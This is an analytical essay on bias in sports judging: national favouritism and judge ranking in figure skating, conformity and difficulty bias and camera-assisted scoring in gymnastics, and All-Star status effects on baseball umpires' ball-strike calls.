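The benefit rose by about 20% when secrecy began, though Zitzewitz notes that the rise was not statistically significant. The standard errors of the first two estimates are 0.043 and 0.035, so the rise of 0.011 has a standard error of about 0.055, about five times the rise itself. The data are compatible with secrecy having either abolished the benefit or tripled it.

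The average panel grew from 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have diluted any one judge's favouritism, and the new system put about half of the variation in total scores outside individual judges' control. The benefit still did not fall, which makes the result look worse for the ISU. However, the ISU introduced secrecy together with the random draw and the larger panels, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate secrecy's effect. Zitzewitz found no sign that secrecy worked, but his evidence that it did harm is weak.

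The benefit of having a compatriot on the panel seems to come from the judging. Under the new system, neither base values nor deductions for falls changed significantly when a skater had a compatriot judge, so she was probably skating no better. But the method cannot show whether panels with or without a compatriot score more accurately. Zitzewitz acknowledges that a compatriot judge might be correcting an unfair bias against skaters from her country.

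His earlier work had implied that only 25–30% of the benefit came from the compatriot's own marks, and the rest from other judges raising theirs. He also found signs that vote trading continued after the reforms. A compatriot judging another discipline at the same event raised a skater's combined execution and component marks by 0.094 points, compared with 0.390 for a compatriot on her own panel. More recent data make the vote-trading explanation less certain. *Taste or Strategy?* found that other judges' apparent generosity towards a colleague's compatriot fell by half, and was no longer significant for total scores, once the analysis controlled for factors such as the skater's past placings and choreographer. A federation may send more judges abroad when its skaters are improving, which would make its judges appear to help them more than they do.

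### The return to named judges

The ISU ended anonymous judging after the 2015/16 season. The American federation had opposed it from the beginning, arguing that outsiders could no longer monitor the judges, and never adopted it at national competitions. Russia had also opposed it by 2006, and in 2012 Zitzewitz recommended a return to open marks. It is unclear which of these objections persuaded the ISU.

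Because judges were named again, *Taste or Strategy?* could compare 620 judges' marks over ten seasons. It measures scores as a percentage of roughly the best score in the same season and type of programme. On this scale, judges gave skaters from their own country an average of 2.43% more than their colleagues did in the first two seasons, 1.92% more in the seasons after the 2018 Olympics and 1.44% more from 2021/22 onwards.

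Publication alone probably doesn't explain the decline, because favouritism fell in two steps, and the first came two years after secrecy ended. Before the first step, the ISU suspended two Chinese judges for national bias at the 2018 Olympics and told the commission that reviews judges' marks to report suspected bias at every competition. Around the time of the second, it suspended another judge and required the commission to compare a judge's score for each skater with that judge's scores for the skaters placed just above and below. Closer review and the threat of punishment are therefore more likely causes, although the ISU also changed the grading scale in 2018.

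Some of the remaining favouritism seems to be deliberate. When a random draw set the start order, judges gave a compatriot who skated first a 1.99% bonus and one who skated last a 1.29% bonus. A judge's sincere liking for her country's style of skating should not depend on the skating order, so at least a fifth of the average bonus needs another explanation. *Taste or Strategy?* proposes that a judge marking an early skater doesn't yet know how large a bonus would make a difference. Judges also marked down their compatriots' close rivals in the second stage of competitions, though by only about 0.2% each.

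The bonus was largest where judges had the most room for interpretation. It was about twice as large in ice dance as in the men's and women's events, and among elements it was largest for step and choreographic sequences. Reputation can probably influence scores most in the same places, as Findlay's experiment suggested.

### The fear of standing out

Closer review may encourage judges to conform with one another. Jungmin Lee analysed the world championships of 2001 to 2003 and found that judges avoided outlying marks. His explanation, as Cheng and Gonzalez summarise it, is that national federations stop assigning judges whose marks deviate widely from their colleagues'.

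A judge who wants to stay close to the panel has to guess what the others will give, and a skater's reputation is one clue they all share. Suppose all nine judges think a champion's composition deserves 8.50, but each expects the others to give her 9.00 because of her reputation. If each moves halfway towards the expected mark, they all give 8.75. The champion gains a quarter point that no judge believes she earned, and no judge's mark stands out. Judges can show this form of conformity bias without seeing each other's marks.

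Secrecy should have weakened this motive, because a federation could no longer tell which of its judges had given an unusual mark. Open marks discourage judges from favouring compatriots, but they should also strengthen this motive, and so may discourage judges from giving a champion an unexpectedly low mark.

### Do jumps raise the component marks?

The component marks were supposed to be independent of the technical score, but the two were closely related. Cheng and Gonzalez analysed results from 208 competitions in the 2018/19 season and found that the technical score explained at least 88.9% of the variance in component scores in every discipline, and 94.4% in ice dance. They interpret this as a difficulty bias, in which judges give higher component marks to skaters who attempt harder elements.

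Their data are poorly suited to showing that because the skaters range from beginners to world champions, and beginners are usually worse than champions at both jumping and interpreting music. Cheng and Gonzalez say the trend holds within each level, but their R² values are for all levels combined.

Zitzewitz's data allow a rough check among skaters in the same round of an international competition. In his sample from 2003 to 2009, the standard deviation was 6.77 points for technical scores, 5.95 for component scores and 12.01 for total scores. Leaving aside the small deductions, the correlation r between technical and component scores must satisfy

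12.01² = 6.77² + 5.95² + 2r × 6.77 × 5.95

which gives an r of about 0.78 and an R² of about 0.6. The link is still strong, but much weaker than in the pooled data.

Real skill could explain much of what remains. The mark for skating skills covers edge control and flow, which also help a skater to jump, and a fall can spoil a performance as well as an element. If judges were simply impressed by difficulty, their execution grades should also rise clearly with base value. Zitzewitz describes the two as essentially uncorrelated, and his standard deviations imply a correlation of only about 0.27. This is weak evidence against such a bias, however, because harder elements are also harder to perform well, which could hide it.

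It is more troubling that the five component marks were so highly correlated with one another. The standard deviation of their sum was 4.73, almost as large as the 4.85 obtained by adding their separate standard deviations, which implies an average correlation of about 0.94. Judges would produce this pattern if they formed one overall impression and wrote it down five times, and a skater's reputation could easily influence that impression. But the pattern would also appear if skaters who are good at one component are usually about as good at the others.

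A better test would follow one programme through a season. Its choreography changes little, so its composition mark should not rise much on days when the skater lands her jumps. If it does, the jumps are probably influencing the mark. A rise after the skater wins a major medal would suggest that reputation matters too. *Taste or Strategy?* makes a similar comparison and reports that skaters' total scores were higher by 2.8% of the scale after they had placed at a World Championships than before. But the skaters may have improved, and a total score cannot separate improvement from reputation.

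The link between technical and component scores is poor evidence of reputation bias, but it does show that giving separate marks does not guarantee that judges assess each aspect independently.

### The 2026 Olympics

National favouritism was still easy to find at the 2026 Winter Olympics. Lev Akabas, of the sports business site Sportico, found that 30 of the 36 judges in the short programmes scored their own country's skaters higher than their colleagues did. If each judge had been equally likely to be above or below the others, a result this lopsided would occur about one time in 29,000. On average, judges scored compatriots 1.93 points higher than their colleagues did in the short programme and 3.34 points higher in the long one. Divided among nine judges, this adds about 0.6 points to a skater's total over both programmes, which matters only in a close contest.

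The French couple, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron, won a close ice dance competition. According to *Less human, more AI*, the French judge, Jézabel Dabouis, gave them 137.45 points and gave the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates 129.74. Her score for the Americans was the lowest on the panel, and seven of the nine judges gave them more than 132.

The same article says that trimming removed her score for the Americans but not her score for the French. However, the ISU trims each element and component separately, not judges' totals, so a judge with the lowest total will often have given some marks that were not the lowest and still counted. BroBible's *Data Shows Clear Bias In Figure Skating Scoring At Winter Olympics* reports that the ISU defended the panel by saying that a range of scores is normal. A range is normal, but random disagreement would not favour judges' compatriots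 so consistently.

*Taste or Strategy?* tested how much results depended on which judges were on the panel by repeatedly drawing new panels under the ISU's rules and rescoring every performance. The winner changed in 45–57% of the redraws in ice dance and 20–27% in the women's event. These figures reflect honest disagreement between judges as well as bias, but they show that a trimmed mean cannot reliably separate two close performances. The paper recommends keeping judges from the leading skaters' federations off the panel where possible.

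### Ranking the judges

At its congress in June, the ISU (2026) announced a system for ranking judges, which it developed with a company called Maelstrom using data from 84 competitions and more than 500 judges over three seasons. The system assesses judges' accuracy, consistency and fairness, and the ISU will use the rankings to appoint judges for the World Championships from the 2026/27 season. Slater (2026) reports in *ISU Congress 2026* that the ISU plans to extend the rankings to other major events but to make no major changes to the sport's rules before 2030.

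Choosing judges centrally could help reduce national bias. Zitzewitz found in earlier research that skating federations tended to pick judges with a record of strong bias, whereas the central body in ski jumping picked those with the least.

Viewers' notes on Maelstrom's presentation, posted in the Golden Skate forum thread *ISU Congress 2026* (cocteautwin, 2026), suggest that the system compares each judge with the average judge. The notes also mention a plan to add expert feedback in 2026/27, because an outlying mark is sometimes correct. They report that 15 to 20 of 51 Olympic judges showed significant bias towards their own country's skaters. Akabas found a larger share, but he counted every judge who favoured compatriots, even slightly.

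Comparing judges with the panel's average can expose national favouritism, because judges from different countries favour different skaters, but it can't expose a bias that they share. Suppose eight judges add a quarter point for a champion's reputation and the ninth marks only the skating. The average is then 0.22 points too high, so the ninth judge appears to be wrong by 0.22 and each of the others by only 0.03. The most accurate judge therefore gets the worst rating, which gives judges who know this another reason to follow the champion's reputation.

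*Judging the Judges* (2018), which rates judges against their peers in eight sports, found that judges agree more closely about the best athletes in every sport except dressage. Excellence may be easier to recognise than mediocrity, or judges may agree because they all know who the best athletes are. Comparing judges with their peers can't show which explanation is right. Expert reviewers could correct some of the errors, but one who recognises the champion may share the panel's bias.

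Cameras offer a standard that doesn't depend on other judges. Reuters' *Olympics-Figure Skating turns to AI to tackle judging controversies* (2026) describes a system of six cameras around the rink that determines whether a skater completed a jump's rotation and which edge she took off from. The ISU's *Balancing Tradition and Innovation* (2026) says that judges will use such tools for support in 2026/27 and that the ISU may later build them into the scoring.

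The technical panel may need help from cameras more than its reputation for objectivity suggests. *Taste or Strategy?* found that skaters scored 0.37% of the scale higher when the head of the technical panel came from their country, and 0.86% higher at major championships. Zitzewitz had found no such effect in the earlier data. The panel's decisions set the base values that enter every judge's score, so dropping the highest and lowest scores cannot remove any bias in those decisions. Cameras could remove it, but they do not measure composition or presentation, where a famous name probably helps most.

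Skaters also have virtually no formal way to challenge a score during a competition, as *The Push for Real Time Score Inquiries in Figure Skating* points out. The ISU has said it is reviewing the matter but has not committed to a change. In July the ISU (2026) put Emilie Billow, its first head of officials for figure skating, in charge of training, evaluating and appointing judges. In October she discussed accountability and the role of technology with Kellar (2026) in *The New Head of Officials Promises Quality, Consistency*.

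## Gymnastics panels, shared scores and the monitoring of judges

Skating judges who give several component marks may be recording one overall impression several times. Gymnastics guards against this by having different people judge the two parts of the score. The International Gymnastics Federation (FIG), which now calls itself World Gymnastics, introduced this arrangement after the 2004 Olympics. Before that, according to Nautilus, judges gave each routine a start value of up to 10, depending on its skills, and deducted for mistakes. An uproar in Athens over the high-bar score of the Russian gymnast Alexei Nemov helped end the old system.

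A difficulty panel now adds up the value of what the gymnast performed, with no upper limit, and an execution panel deducts from 10 for faults. A judge who admires a gymnast can therefore inflate only one of her two scores. But both panels see who is performing and for which country, so a champion can gain on both scores if both panels think highly of her. *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* notes that execution judges usually also know how hard the routine will be, because they have seen it at earlier competitions or in the warm-up.

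### Harder routines and higher execution marks

Morgan and Rotthoff (2014) found in *The Harder the Task, the Higher the Score* that gymnasts who attempted harder routines at the 2009 World Championships received higher execution scores, even though harder routines offer more opportunities for mistakes. They called this difficulty bias.

Rotthoff's study of the 2013 championships shows how large the effect may be. He expressed difficulty and execution in standard deviations from the average and compared each gymnast's routines on different apparatus with one another, so that differences in general ability could not produce the result. For women, the relation between difficulty D and execution E was

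E = 0.195 D − 0.147 D² + other terms

For men, the coefficients were −0.009 and 0.037, neither distinguishable from zero. The difference between the sexes is clearest in the squared terms, at about 0.18 (standard error about 0.04). The linear terms differ by about 0.20 (standard error about 0.10), which is only just significant.

With the squared term included, the women's gain in execution score shrinks as difficulty rises. Raising difficulty from one standard deviation below average to average goes with a gain of 0.34 standard deviations in execution, or about 0.3 points. Raising it from average to one standard deviation above goes with a gain of only 0.05 standard deviations, and beyond that the execution score falls. For most women in an elite field, a harder routine brings little or no execution bonus.

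The exception is women from countries that lead the world on the apparatus. When Rotthoff allowed the effect of difficulty to differ for them, a routine one standard deviation harder than average raised their predicted execution score by 0.80 standard deviations and lowered everyone else's by 0.05. Judges may see a hard routine as mastery if the gymnast is from a leading country and as overreaching if she is not. But the same estimates give women from leading countries 0.81 standard deviations less than others for a routine of average difficulty, which is hard to explain as a bonus for reputation.

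Skill is the main rival explanation, because gymnasts choose the difficulty of their routines. Comparing a gymnast with herself controls for her general ability, but most gymnasts are better on some apparatus than on others. A beam specialist attempts a hard beam routine because she is good on beam, and performs it cleanly for the same reason. Rotthoff acknowledges that gymnasts choose their own difficulty and says the ideal test would assign it at random. Morgan and Rotthoff also concede "identification challenges" in the original study.

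Callahan, Mulholland and Rotthoff (2020), in *Cultural Bias*, offer some evidence that judges are responsible for the link between difficulty and execution marks. Using the 2009 scores, they found that difficulty raised execution marks more when the judge's country and the gymnast's country had a trade agreement. A gymnast's skill doesn't depend on who is judging her, but countries with many trade agreements may also produce stronger gymnasts, so the finding is convincing only to the extent that it compares judges marking the same routine. Some difficulty bias in women's gymnastics seems likely, but skill could account for most of the link.

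### Judges who see one another's marks

In some judged sports, the judges learn their colleagues' marks after each performance, a practice known as open feedback. Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues (2006), in *The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping*, ran an experiment to test whether this makes judges conform. Several of the same researchers had reported in 2004 that it did in synchronised swimming.

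The team's 2008 gymnastics experiment, which *Judging the Judges* cites as evidence of conformity bias, also tested why judges conform. The researchers randomly divided 23 certified Flemish judges into panels of up to five. Every panel rated the same 30 vaults on video, in two sets of 15. Each panel received feedback during both sets, only the first, only the second, or neither.

In the first set, marks varied less within the panels that had feedback. Panels that lost the feedback in the second set still conformed. Fear of standing out could not alone explain this, because colleagues could no longer see each judge's marks. The researchers concluded that the judges were unsure what a vault deserved and used one another's marks as information. Psychologists call this informational influence, as distinct from normative influence, which is conformity from fear of standing out.

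That is a reasonable conclusion about judges watching videos, who had little to lose by disagreeing. In competition, a federation may stop assigning those of its judges whose marks are unusual, as Lee's work on skating suggests, so both kinds of influence could operate. The experiment was also small. Twenty-three judges make at least five panels, but probably not many more, and the design had four combinations of feedback, so one unusually like-minded panel could have affected the result considerably.

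Closer agreement doesn't make a panel more accurate. Suppose five judges would independently give a vault 8.8, 9.0, 9.2, 9.4 and 9.6, and each then moves halfway towards the average. The marks become 9.0, 9.1, 9.2, 9.3 and 9.4. The average is still 9.2, so the gymnast's score is as accurate as before, but the panel appears twice as consistent. Feedback can also make scores less accurate if the first marks the judges see are inflated, because the judges may adopt the inflated standard and keep it.

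Some of the sport's rules give judges reason to conform. According to FIG, the chair of an aerobic gymnastics panel asks a judge whose mark deviates significantly to consider changing it, although the judge may refuse. FIG also requires the two difficulty judges to compare their scores and submit a single one. Discussion makes sense for difficulty, where one judge may have missed an element. It is riskier for execution, where the judge with the unusual mark may be the only one not influenced by the gymnast's reputation.

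Rhythmic gymnastics has begun to display each judge's deductions as they happen. sportsgrooveplus' *World Gymnastics introduces real-time scoring* (2026) describes the system, which was built by the watchmaker Seiko. The federation planned to try it at a World Cup in Sofia in March before using it at the world championships in August. The superior jury, which oversees the judging panels, can see every evaluation at once, which should make it easier to hold judges to account. But the Flemish results suggest that organisers should hide the display from the judges until the competition is over, because judges can keep conforming after the feedback stops.

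### A rating for each judge

FIG began work on its Judge Evaluation Program in 2006 and still lists it in the *Appendix to the Code of Points 2025-2028*. Hugues Mercier and Sandro Heiniger rebuilt the program's statistics using data from 21 competitions held from 2013 to 2016, which included 78,696 execution marks in artistic gymnastics alone. They describe the method in *Judging the Judges*, a gymnastics paper with the same title as their study of eight sports.

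Mercier and Heiniger first set a reference score for each routine, which they call the control score, c. They used the median of all available marks, including those from outside reviewers where these existed. A judge who gives the mark s has an apparent error of s − c.

These errors were smaller for better routines, so an error of 0.3 points means more on a fine routine than on a poor one. Mercier and Heiniger therefore estimated a typical error for each level of quality,

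σ(c) = α + β exp(γc)

with a minimum of 0.05. They fitted α, β and γ separately for each apparatus, because a pommel horse routine, for example, is harder to judge than a vault. Each mark then gets a score m, and each judge gets a rating M:

m = (s − c) / σ(c)

M = √(average of m²)

A judge who always matches the control score has a rating of 0, and a judge with typical errors has a rating of about 1. Suppose the typical error is 0.1 points for an excellent vault and 0.3 for a poor one. A judge whose score is 0.3 points from the control score gets an m of 3 for the excellent vault but only 1 for the poor one.

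Occasional favouritism hardly changes this rating. If a judge with a rating of 1 starts giving one gymnast in fifty a bonus of two typical errors, the average of m² rises from 1 to 1.08, and the rating from 1 to 1.04. The program therefore also flags individual marks that differ from the control score by more than 2 × σ(c) × M and by more than 0.1 points.

This threshold is stricter for precise judges. Where the typical error is 0.2 points, the program flags a precise judge with a rating of 0.5 for differences above 0.2 points, but an erratic judge with a rating of 1.5 only for differences above 0.6. The erratic judge could therefore favour a gymnast by half a point without being flagged, though the poor rating should keep that judge away from major competitions. Mercier and Heiniger also warn that a flagged mark may be an honest mistake, or may be right when the rest of the panel is wrong.

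As with skating's judge rankings, neither check can detect a bias that all the judges share, because the median contains the same bias and it cancels out of s − c. A judge who resists the bias again looks inaccurate, and the penalty is greatest when the routine is excellent, as a star's usually is. Suppose a panel gives a famous gymnast 0.2 points too much and one judge gives her the correct mark. If the routine is excellent and the typical error is 0.1, that judge gets an m of −2. If the routine is poor and the typical error is 0.3, the same disagreement gives an m of only −0.67. Judges who want good ratings therefore have the most reason to agree with the panel about the best gymnasts.

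FIG's use of expert judges shows how hard it is to find a better reference. Two "reference judges", picked by the federation itself, marked each routine alongside the five execution judges. If the two agreed with each other but differed enough from the panel, the final execution score was the average of the panel's score and theirs. Each reference judge then had a weight of one quarter, compared with one sixth for each of the three panel judges whose marks remained after trimming.

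Mercier and Heiniger found that reference judges in artistic gymnastics were not significantly more accurate than panel judges (p = 0.18). In other disciplines they were either indistinguishable from panel judges or less accurate, so Mercier and Heiniger recommended that FIG stop giving reference judges extra power. The advice was sensible because two judges are a small panel. But the comparison, like the ratings, treats the consensus as the correct score, so it shows only that reference judges were no closer to the consensus than panel judges.

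FIG's technical committees also review videos after competitions. At the time of the study, between two and seven members assessed each routine. Some committees discussed each routine and agreed on a score, and members might know the original marks or be friends with the judges who gave them. Independent scoring with the original marks hidden would remove these problems, but reviewers would still recognise famous gymnasts.

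### Measuring body positions by camera

Gymnastics, like skating, is turning to cameras for a reference that doesn't come from other judges. FIG and the Japanese technology company Fujitsu have been developing the Judging Support System since 2017. Four to eight cameras surround each apparatus, according to Life.ru's *Международная федерация гимнастики хочет заменить судей на ИИ* (2026), which draws on The Athletic's interview with FIG's president, Morinari Watanabe. The software locates the gymnast's joints and limbs, builds a 3D model of the performance and measures the angles between body parts.

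The system was first used officially at the 2019 World Championships, where the superior jury could consult it on four apparatus to confirm difficulty scores, but only after an inquiry or when a score was blocked (*Fujitsu video analysis at Worlds*, 2019). Fujitsu's *Judging Support System Co-development with FIG* lists five apparatus in 2021 and seven in 2022, and Fujitsu (2023) announced that the system would be used on all ten at that year's championships in Antwerp. In 2025, FIG planned to expand its use in Jakarta to support the difficulty panel.

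At the World Championships in Rotterdam in October 2026, people still decided the final marks. Life.ru reports that judges had access to the system's analysis on all ten apparatus for the first time. Fujitsu had already announced a ten-apparatus system in 2023, so the change was probably in how judges could use it.

Judging with cameras requires exact rules, and FIG has been writing them. Its *MAG NLT#03* (2025), a newsletter from the men's technical committee, says that in a piked double forward somersault the knees may bend by up to 45 degrees until the gymnast's back is horizontal in the second somersault. The camera system contains detailed specifications for this element. Rules like this leave a judge less room to decide that a respected gymnast's position was close enough.

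According to the same newsletter, the 2025–2028 rules changed what difficulty judges do when they are unsure whether to credit an element. They used to give the gymnast the benefit of the doubt, but must now withhold credit and leave the coach to request a review. This should leave less room for reputation bias, although a judge may feel less doubt about a gymnast who usually completes the element. It also makes results depend more on coaches' inquiries. At the 2024 Olympics, an inquiry added 0.1 points to the American Jordan Chiles's floor score and moved her from fifth to third. The Court of Arbitration for Sport then upheld a Romanian complaint that her team had filed the inquiry four seconds late, and the medal went to Ana Bărbosu. In January 2026, a Swiss court sent the case back for a new examination of the video evidence.

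How judges use the system matters as much as how accurately it measures. Suppose two gymnasts each perform an element that may be incomplete, and the judge expects the famous one to have completed it. If the judge checks only the unknown gymnast's angle, an accurate camera will make the treatment of the two gymnasts less equal. The system should therefore check every instance of an element, whether or not a judge asks.

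There is little evidence of how accurate computerised gymnastics judging is. Allen, Fenton and Parry found very little literature evaluating the technology in *Computerised gymnastics judging scoring system implementation*, and Fujitsu's own account of its system's official use gives no error rates. Useful figures would show how often the system is wrong near the limits that decide whether an element counts. For example, if its measurements had a standard deviation of three degrees, it would read a permissible bend of 42 degrees as over the 45-degree limit about 16% of the time. Agreement with human judges would be a poor substitute for such figures, since a system could achieve it by reproducing the judges' biases.

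The system's use in Rotterdam also drew complaints. McCharles (2026), in *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary*, supports the project but says the software can't analyse curved lines of the body. He suspects it led judges to downgrade piked and straight-body positions they had accepted only weeks earlier, though he calls this an assumption. In *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu Judging Support System* (2026), he reports that Hardy Fink, a veteran judge who attended the championships, has sent the federation a list of concerns and possible improvements.

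Even if the system never sets a mark, it could help researchers find biases that judges share. They could compare execution marks for routines with the same measured faults to see whether more famous gymnasts, or those with harder routines, still score higher. Reviewers could also mark the three-dimensional animation without seeing the gymnast's face or national colours, although they might recognise a distinctive routine.

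Watanabe wants to automate scoring entirely and leave people to settle disputed cases. He hopes to use the system at the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. His attempts to introduce it at the Tokyo and Paris Games failed because the Swiss company Omega has exclusive rights to Olympic timing and scoring, and its contract runs until 2032.

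## Baseball umpires and All-Star pitchers

Baseball researchers can check an umpire's call against a measurement rather than other judges' opinions, whereas gymnastics is only beginning to get such measurements. Since 2007, cameras in every major-league ballpark have recorded where each pitch crossed home plate. With these records, even a bias that all umpires share shows up as a pattern of errors.

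In *Seeing Stars*, Kim and King (2014) used the camera data to test whether umpires favour famous pitchers. They analysed 756,848 pitches from the 2008 and 2009 seasons that the umpire had to call because the batter did not swing. They measured a pitcher's status by his previous selections for the All-Star Game, an annual exhibition for which fans, players and managers choose the teams, and used "reputation" only for his record of throwing strikes. Both are kinds of past standing, so a call that shifts because of either shows reputation bias.

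Umpires got about 15% of the calls wrong. They called 12.9% of true balls strikes, which helps the pitcher, and 18.8% of true strikes balls, which hurts him. Kim and King estimated how these errors varied with status while holding constant the pitch's type and distance from the edge of the strike zone, the count, the inning, the importance of the situation, the size of the crowd and which team was at home. They also controlled for the umpire and for the pitcher's experience, race, throwing hand and tendency to walk batters. Each additional All-Star selection raised the odds that the umpire would call a ball a strike by 4.8%, and lowered the odds that he would call a strike a ball by 2.7%. The model predicts these error rates:

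| | No selections | Five selections |
|---|---|---|
| True ball called a strike | 12.8% | 14.9% |
| True strike called a ball | 18.9% | 17.2% |

Each team's pitchers throw about 77 such pitches in a game, and two thirds of them are true balls. Over a complete game, a pitcher with five All-Star selections would get about one and a half more favorable calls than a pitcher with none. Kim and King found that a mistaken call changed the team's chance of winning by about 0.3 percentage points, so the advantage would raise that chance by roughly half a percentage point per game.

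Leaning towards a strike for an All-Star probably makes umpires' calls less accurate, unlike taking the count into account, which Green and Daniels found makes them more accurate. For a pitcher with five selections, the lean adds errors on 2.1% of his balls and removes them on 1.7% of his strikes, so it improves accuracy only if more than 2.1/(2.1 + 1.7), or 55%, of his called pitches are true strikes. The figure for the whole sample was 33%, and even an excellent pitcher is unlikely to be that far above it.

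### Status or skill

Kim and King compared balls with balls and strikes with strikes, so the results cannot be explained just by All-Stars throwing more strikes than other pitchers, as they presumably do. But All-Stars might also know where each umpire tends to make mistakes, and aim there. To test this, Kim and King divided the area around the plate into 49 zones and matched All-Stars' pitches with other pitchers' pitches of the same type, in the same zone, on the same count and with the same umpire. They found matches for 153,701 of the 161,345 All-Star pitches.

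Status still made a difference. Having at least one selection raised the odds of a ball being called a strike by 6.7% and lowered the odds of the opposite error by 5.7%. Most of the benefit went to pitchers with several selections:

| All-Star selections, compared with none | Odds that a ball is called a strike | Odds that a strike is called a ball |
|---|---|---|
| One | +2.8% (not significant) | −1.7% (not significant) |
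| Two to four | +16.1% | −12% |
| Five or more | +24.7% | −24.4% |

Most of the zones were more than six inches wide, so two matched pitches could be several inches apart. But Kim and King also controlled for distance from the edge and report that much smaller zones gave the same results.

Mills (2017), in *Umpire Analytics*, suggests an explanation that this matching cannot rule out. The catcher, who crouches in front of the umpire, holds his glove where he wants the pitch to go. When a precise pitcher hits that spot, the glove hardly moves and the pitch looks like a strike. A less precise pitcher may throw the ball to the same place by accident, so the catcher has to reach for it and the pitch looks worse. This would resemble a style effect, because the umpire would be responding to how the pitch looked, not to who threw it. Kim and King controlled for each catcher's general skill at making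 pitches look like strikes, but not for whether he had to reach for a particular pitch. Mills notes that the public data don't include glove movement.

Kim and King's results on control are compatible with either explanation. Among pitchers who rarely walked batters, those with more All-Star selections got noticeably more balls called strikes. Among pitchers who walked about 15% of the batters they faced, status made no clear difference. Umpires may expect more of a star known for his accuracy, but such a star also hits the catcher's glove more often. The group with five or more selections was probably small, and it would have included Greg Maddux and Mariano Rivera, whom Mills describes as control artists. A few pitchers like them could account for much of the large effect in that group.

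The results for batters are harder to explain by the position of the catcher's glove. For each All-Star selection a batter had received, the umpire's odds of calling a ball a strike were 1.3% lower, and the odds of calling a strike a ball were 1.3% higher. A batter doesn't control where the catcher holds the glove, although pitchers may aim differently when they face a star. Mills also found, in data from 2008 to 2010, that better and older pitchers got more strike calls on pitches in the same location. In *Are umpires biased in favor of star pitchers?* (2015), the baseball analyst Phil Birnbaum argued that Kim and King's study doesn't meaningfully support their conclusion. Some reputation bias seems likely despite these objections, but the estimates for pitchers probably overstate it.

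Kim and King expected status to matter most when a pitch was close to the edge of the zone and therefore hard to judge, and this was true of missed strikes. When a strike was a combined three inches from the edges, the umpire missed it 52.7% of the time for a pitcher with no selections and 50.5% of the time for one with five. Near the middle of the zone, there was no difference. For balls called strikes, distance did not significantly change the effect of status on the odds. The extra strike calls would still come mostly near the edge, because the same change in odds changes the probability more when the umpire is unsure. Raising the odds by a quarter turns a 50% chance of a strike call into about 56%, but a 1% chance into about 1.25%.

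The effect was also no larger in important situations or in front of bigger crowds. Kim and King took this as a sign that umpires were not favouring stars deliberately. That is plausible, but an umpire who did so deliberately might do it regardless of the situation or the crowd.

The measurements also contain errors. According to Mills, the cameras located a pitch to within about half an inch, and operators drew the top and bottom of the strike zone by hand for each batter. In the 2007 data, the height of Derek Jeter's zone varied by as much as nine inches between games. Such errors make umpires look less accurate than they are, but would falsely make them look biased towards All-Stars only if the errors differed between famous and unknown pitchers. Smithsonian magazine's *When Algorithms Take the Field* (2025) describes a similar limitation of Hawk-Eye, a tracking system used in several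 sports, which predicts a ball's path instead of replaying its actual position.

### What monitoring changed

The league began monitoring umpires with cameras in 2001, using a system called QuesTec that eventually covered 13 ballparks. Umpires received discs showing every pitch and call. One umpire, Jerry Crawford, said he threw his away. In 2009 the league replaced QuesTec with Zone Evaluation, which gives umpires a detailed online report after each game.

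Umpires then became more accurate. Mills found that they got 85.35% of calls right in 2008 and 89.0% in 2014. *Umpire Accuracy, Variability, and the Automated Ball-Strike System*, which uses a different data source, reports a rise from 90.4% in 2015 to 93.9% in 2024. Monitoring probably explains some of the improvement, but newer umpires improved faster than experienced ones, and eight of the ten most accurate umpires in 2015 had debuted in 2010 or later. Much of the early improvement also came at the lower edge of the strike zone, where umpires called strikes on about a quarter of pitches in 2008 and more than 60% by 2015.

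It is less clear that monitoring reduces bias. Because QuesTec covered only some ballparks, the economist Tobias Moskowitz and the writer Jon Wertheim could compare calls with and without it. Mills reports that they found a bias towards the home team in unmonitored ballparks and a slight bias towards visitors in monitored ones. But Mills found a home advantage between 2008 and 2010, when cameras covered every ballpark. For pitches in the same location, with other factors held constant, a home pitcher's odds of getting a strike call were about 7% higher than a visiting pitcher's.

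The evidence on race is also mixed. In *Strike Three*, Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2007) studied whether umpires favour pitchers of their own race. Mills says that they found such a bias and that it was smaller under monitoring. According to *Study challenges notion that umpires call more strikes for pitchers* (2013), Mills and two colleagues later analysed millions of pitches from 1997 to 2008 and found little statistical evidence of the bias. If the original bias was a statistical accident, its decrease under monitoring can't show whether monitoring works.

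All of Kim and King's data come from ballparks with cameras, so cameras did not eliminate All-Star pitchers' advantage. The study cannot show whether the cameras reduced it, because it includes no games without them.

An overall accuracy grade also gives umpires little reason to stop favouring stars. Kim and King estimate that, over a complete game, an umpire who favours a pitcher with five All-Star selections wrongly gives him about 1.1 extra strikes but misses about 0.4 fewer of his true strikes. The favouritism therefore adds less than one error among about 150 calls. The league could detect it more easily by comparing each umpire's errors on famous and unknown pitchers.

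### Challenges to the umpire's call

In 2026 Major League Baseball introduced the Automated Ball-Strike System. A human umpire still calls every pitch, but players can challenge a call and have it checked by cameras. According to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system upholds the umpire's call. A team with none left at the start of an extra inning receives one for that inning.

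The automated ball-strike (ABS) system overturned 5,686 of 10,557 challenged calls, or 54%, in its first regular season (Associated Press, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, 2026). Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Players challenge only calls they think are wrong, so 54% is not the umpires' overall error rate.

Players also leave many errors unchallenged. The system overturned about 2.3 calls per game. If umpires were as accurate as in 2024, they made about nine mistakes in 150 calls, so challenges corrected only about a quarter of them. This estimate is rough, partly because accuracy studies may define the strike zone differently from the challenge system.

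According to Columbia Business School, Kim predicted in 2014 that All-Star pitchers would lose the most from a review of ball and strike calls, because most errors went in their favour. The error rates in his study suggest a smaller contrast, since about 64% of errors would favour a pitcher with five All-Star selections and 58% would favour one with none. Most errors favour even pitchers with no selections, mainly because batters let so many pitches outside the strike zone go by. All-Stars should still lose more calls than other pitchers if batters challenge equally well against everyone.

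The first season's results don't show whether stars still gain. According to the Associated Press, Houston star Jose Altuve gained 5.6 projected runs through challenges, more than any other batter. Shohei Ohtani of the Los Angeles Dodgers, also a star, lost 5.5 through opponents' challenges, the second-largest loss. Ohtani's loss might mean that umpires had been favouring him, but by the same logic they had been treating Altuve harshly. These totals also depend on how many close pitches each batter doesn't swing at and how well his opponents choose their challenges.

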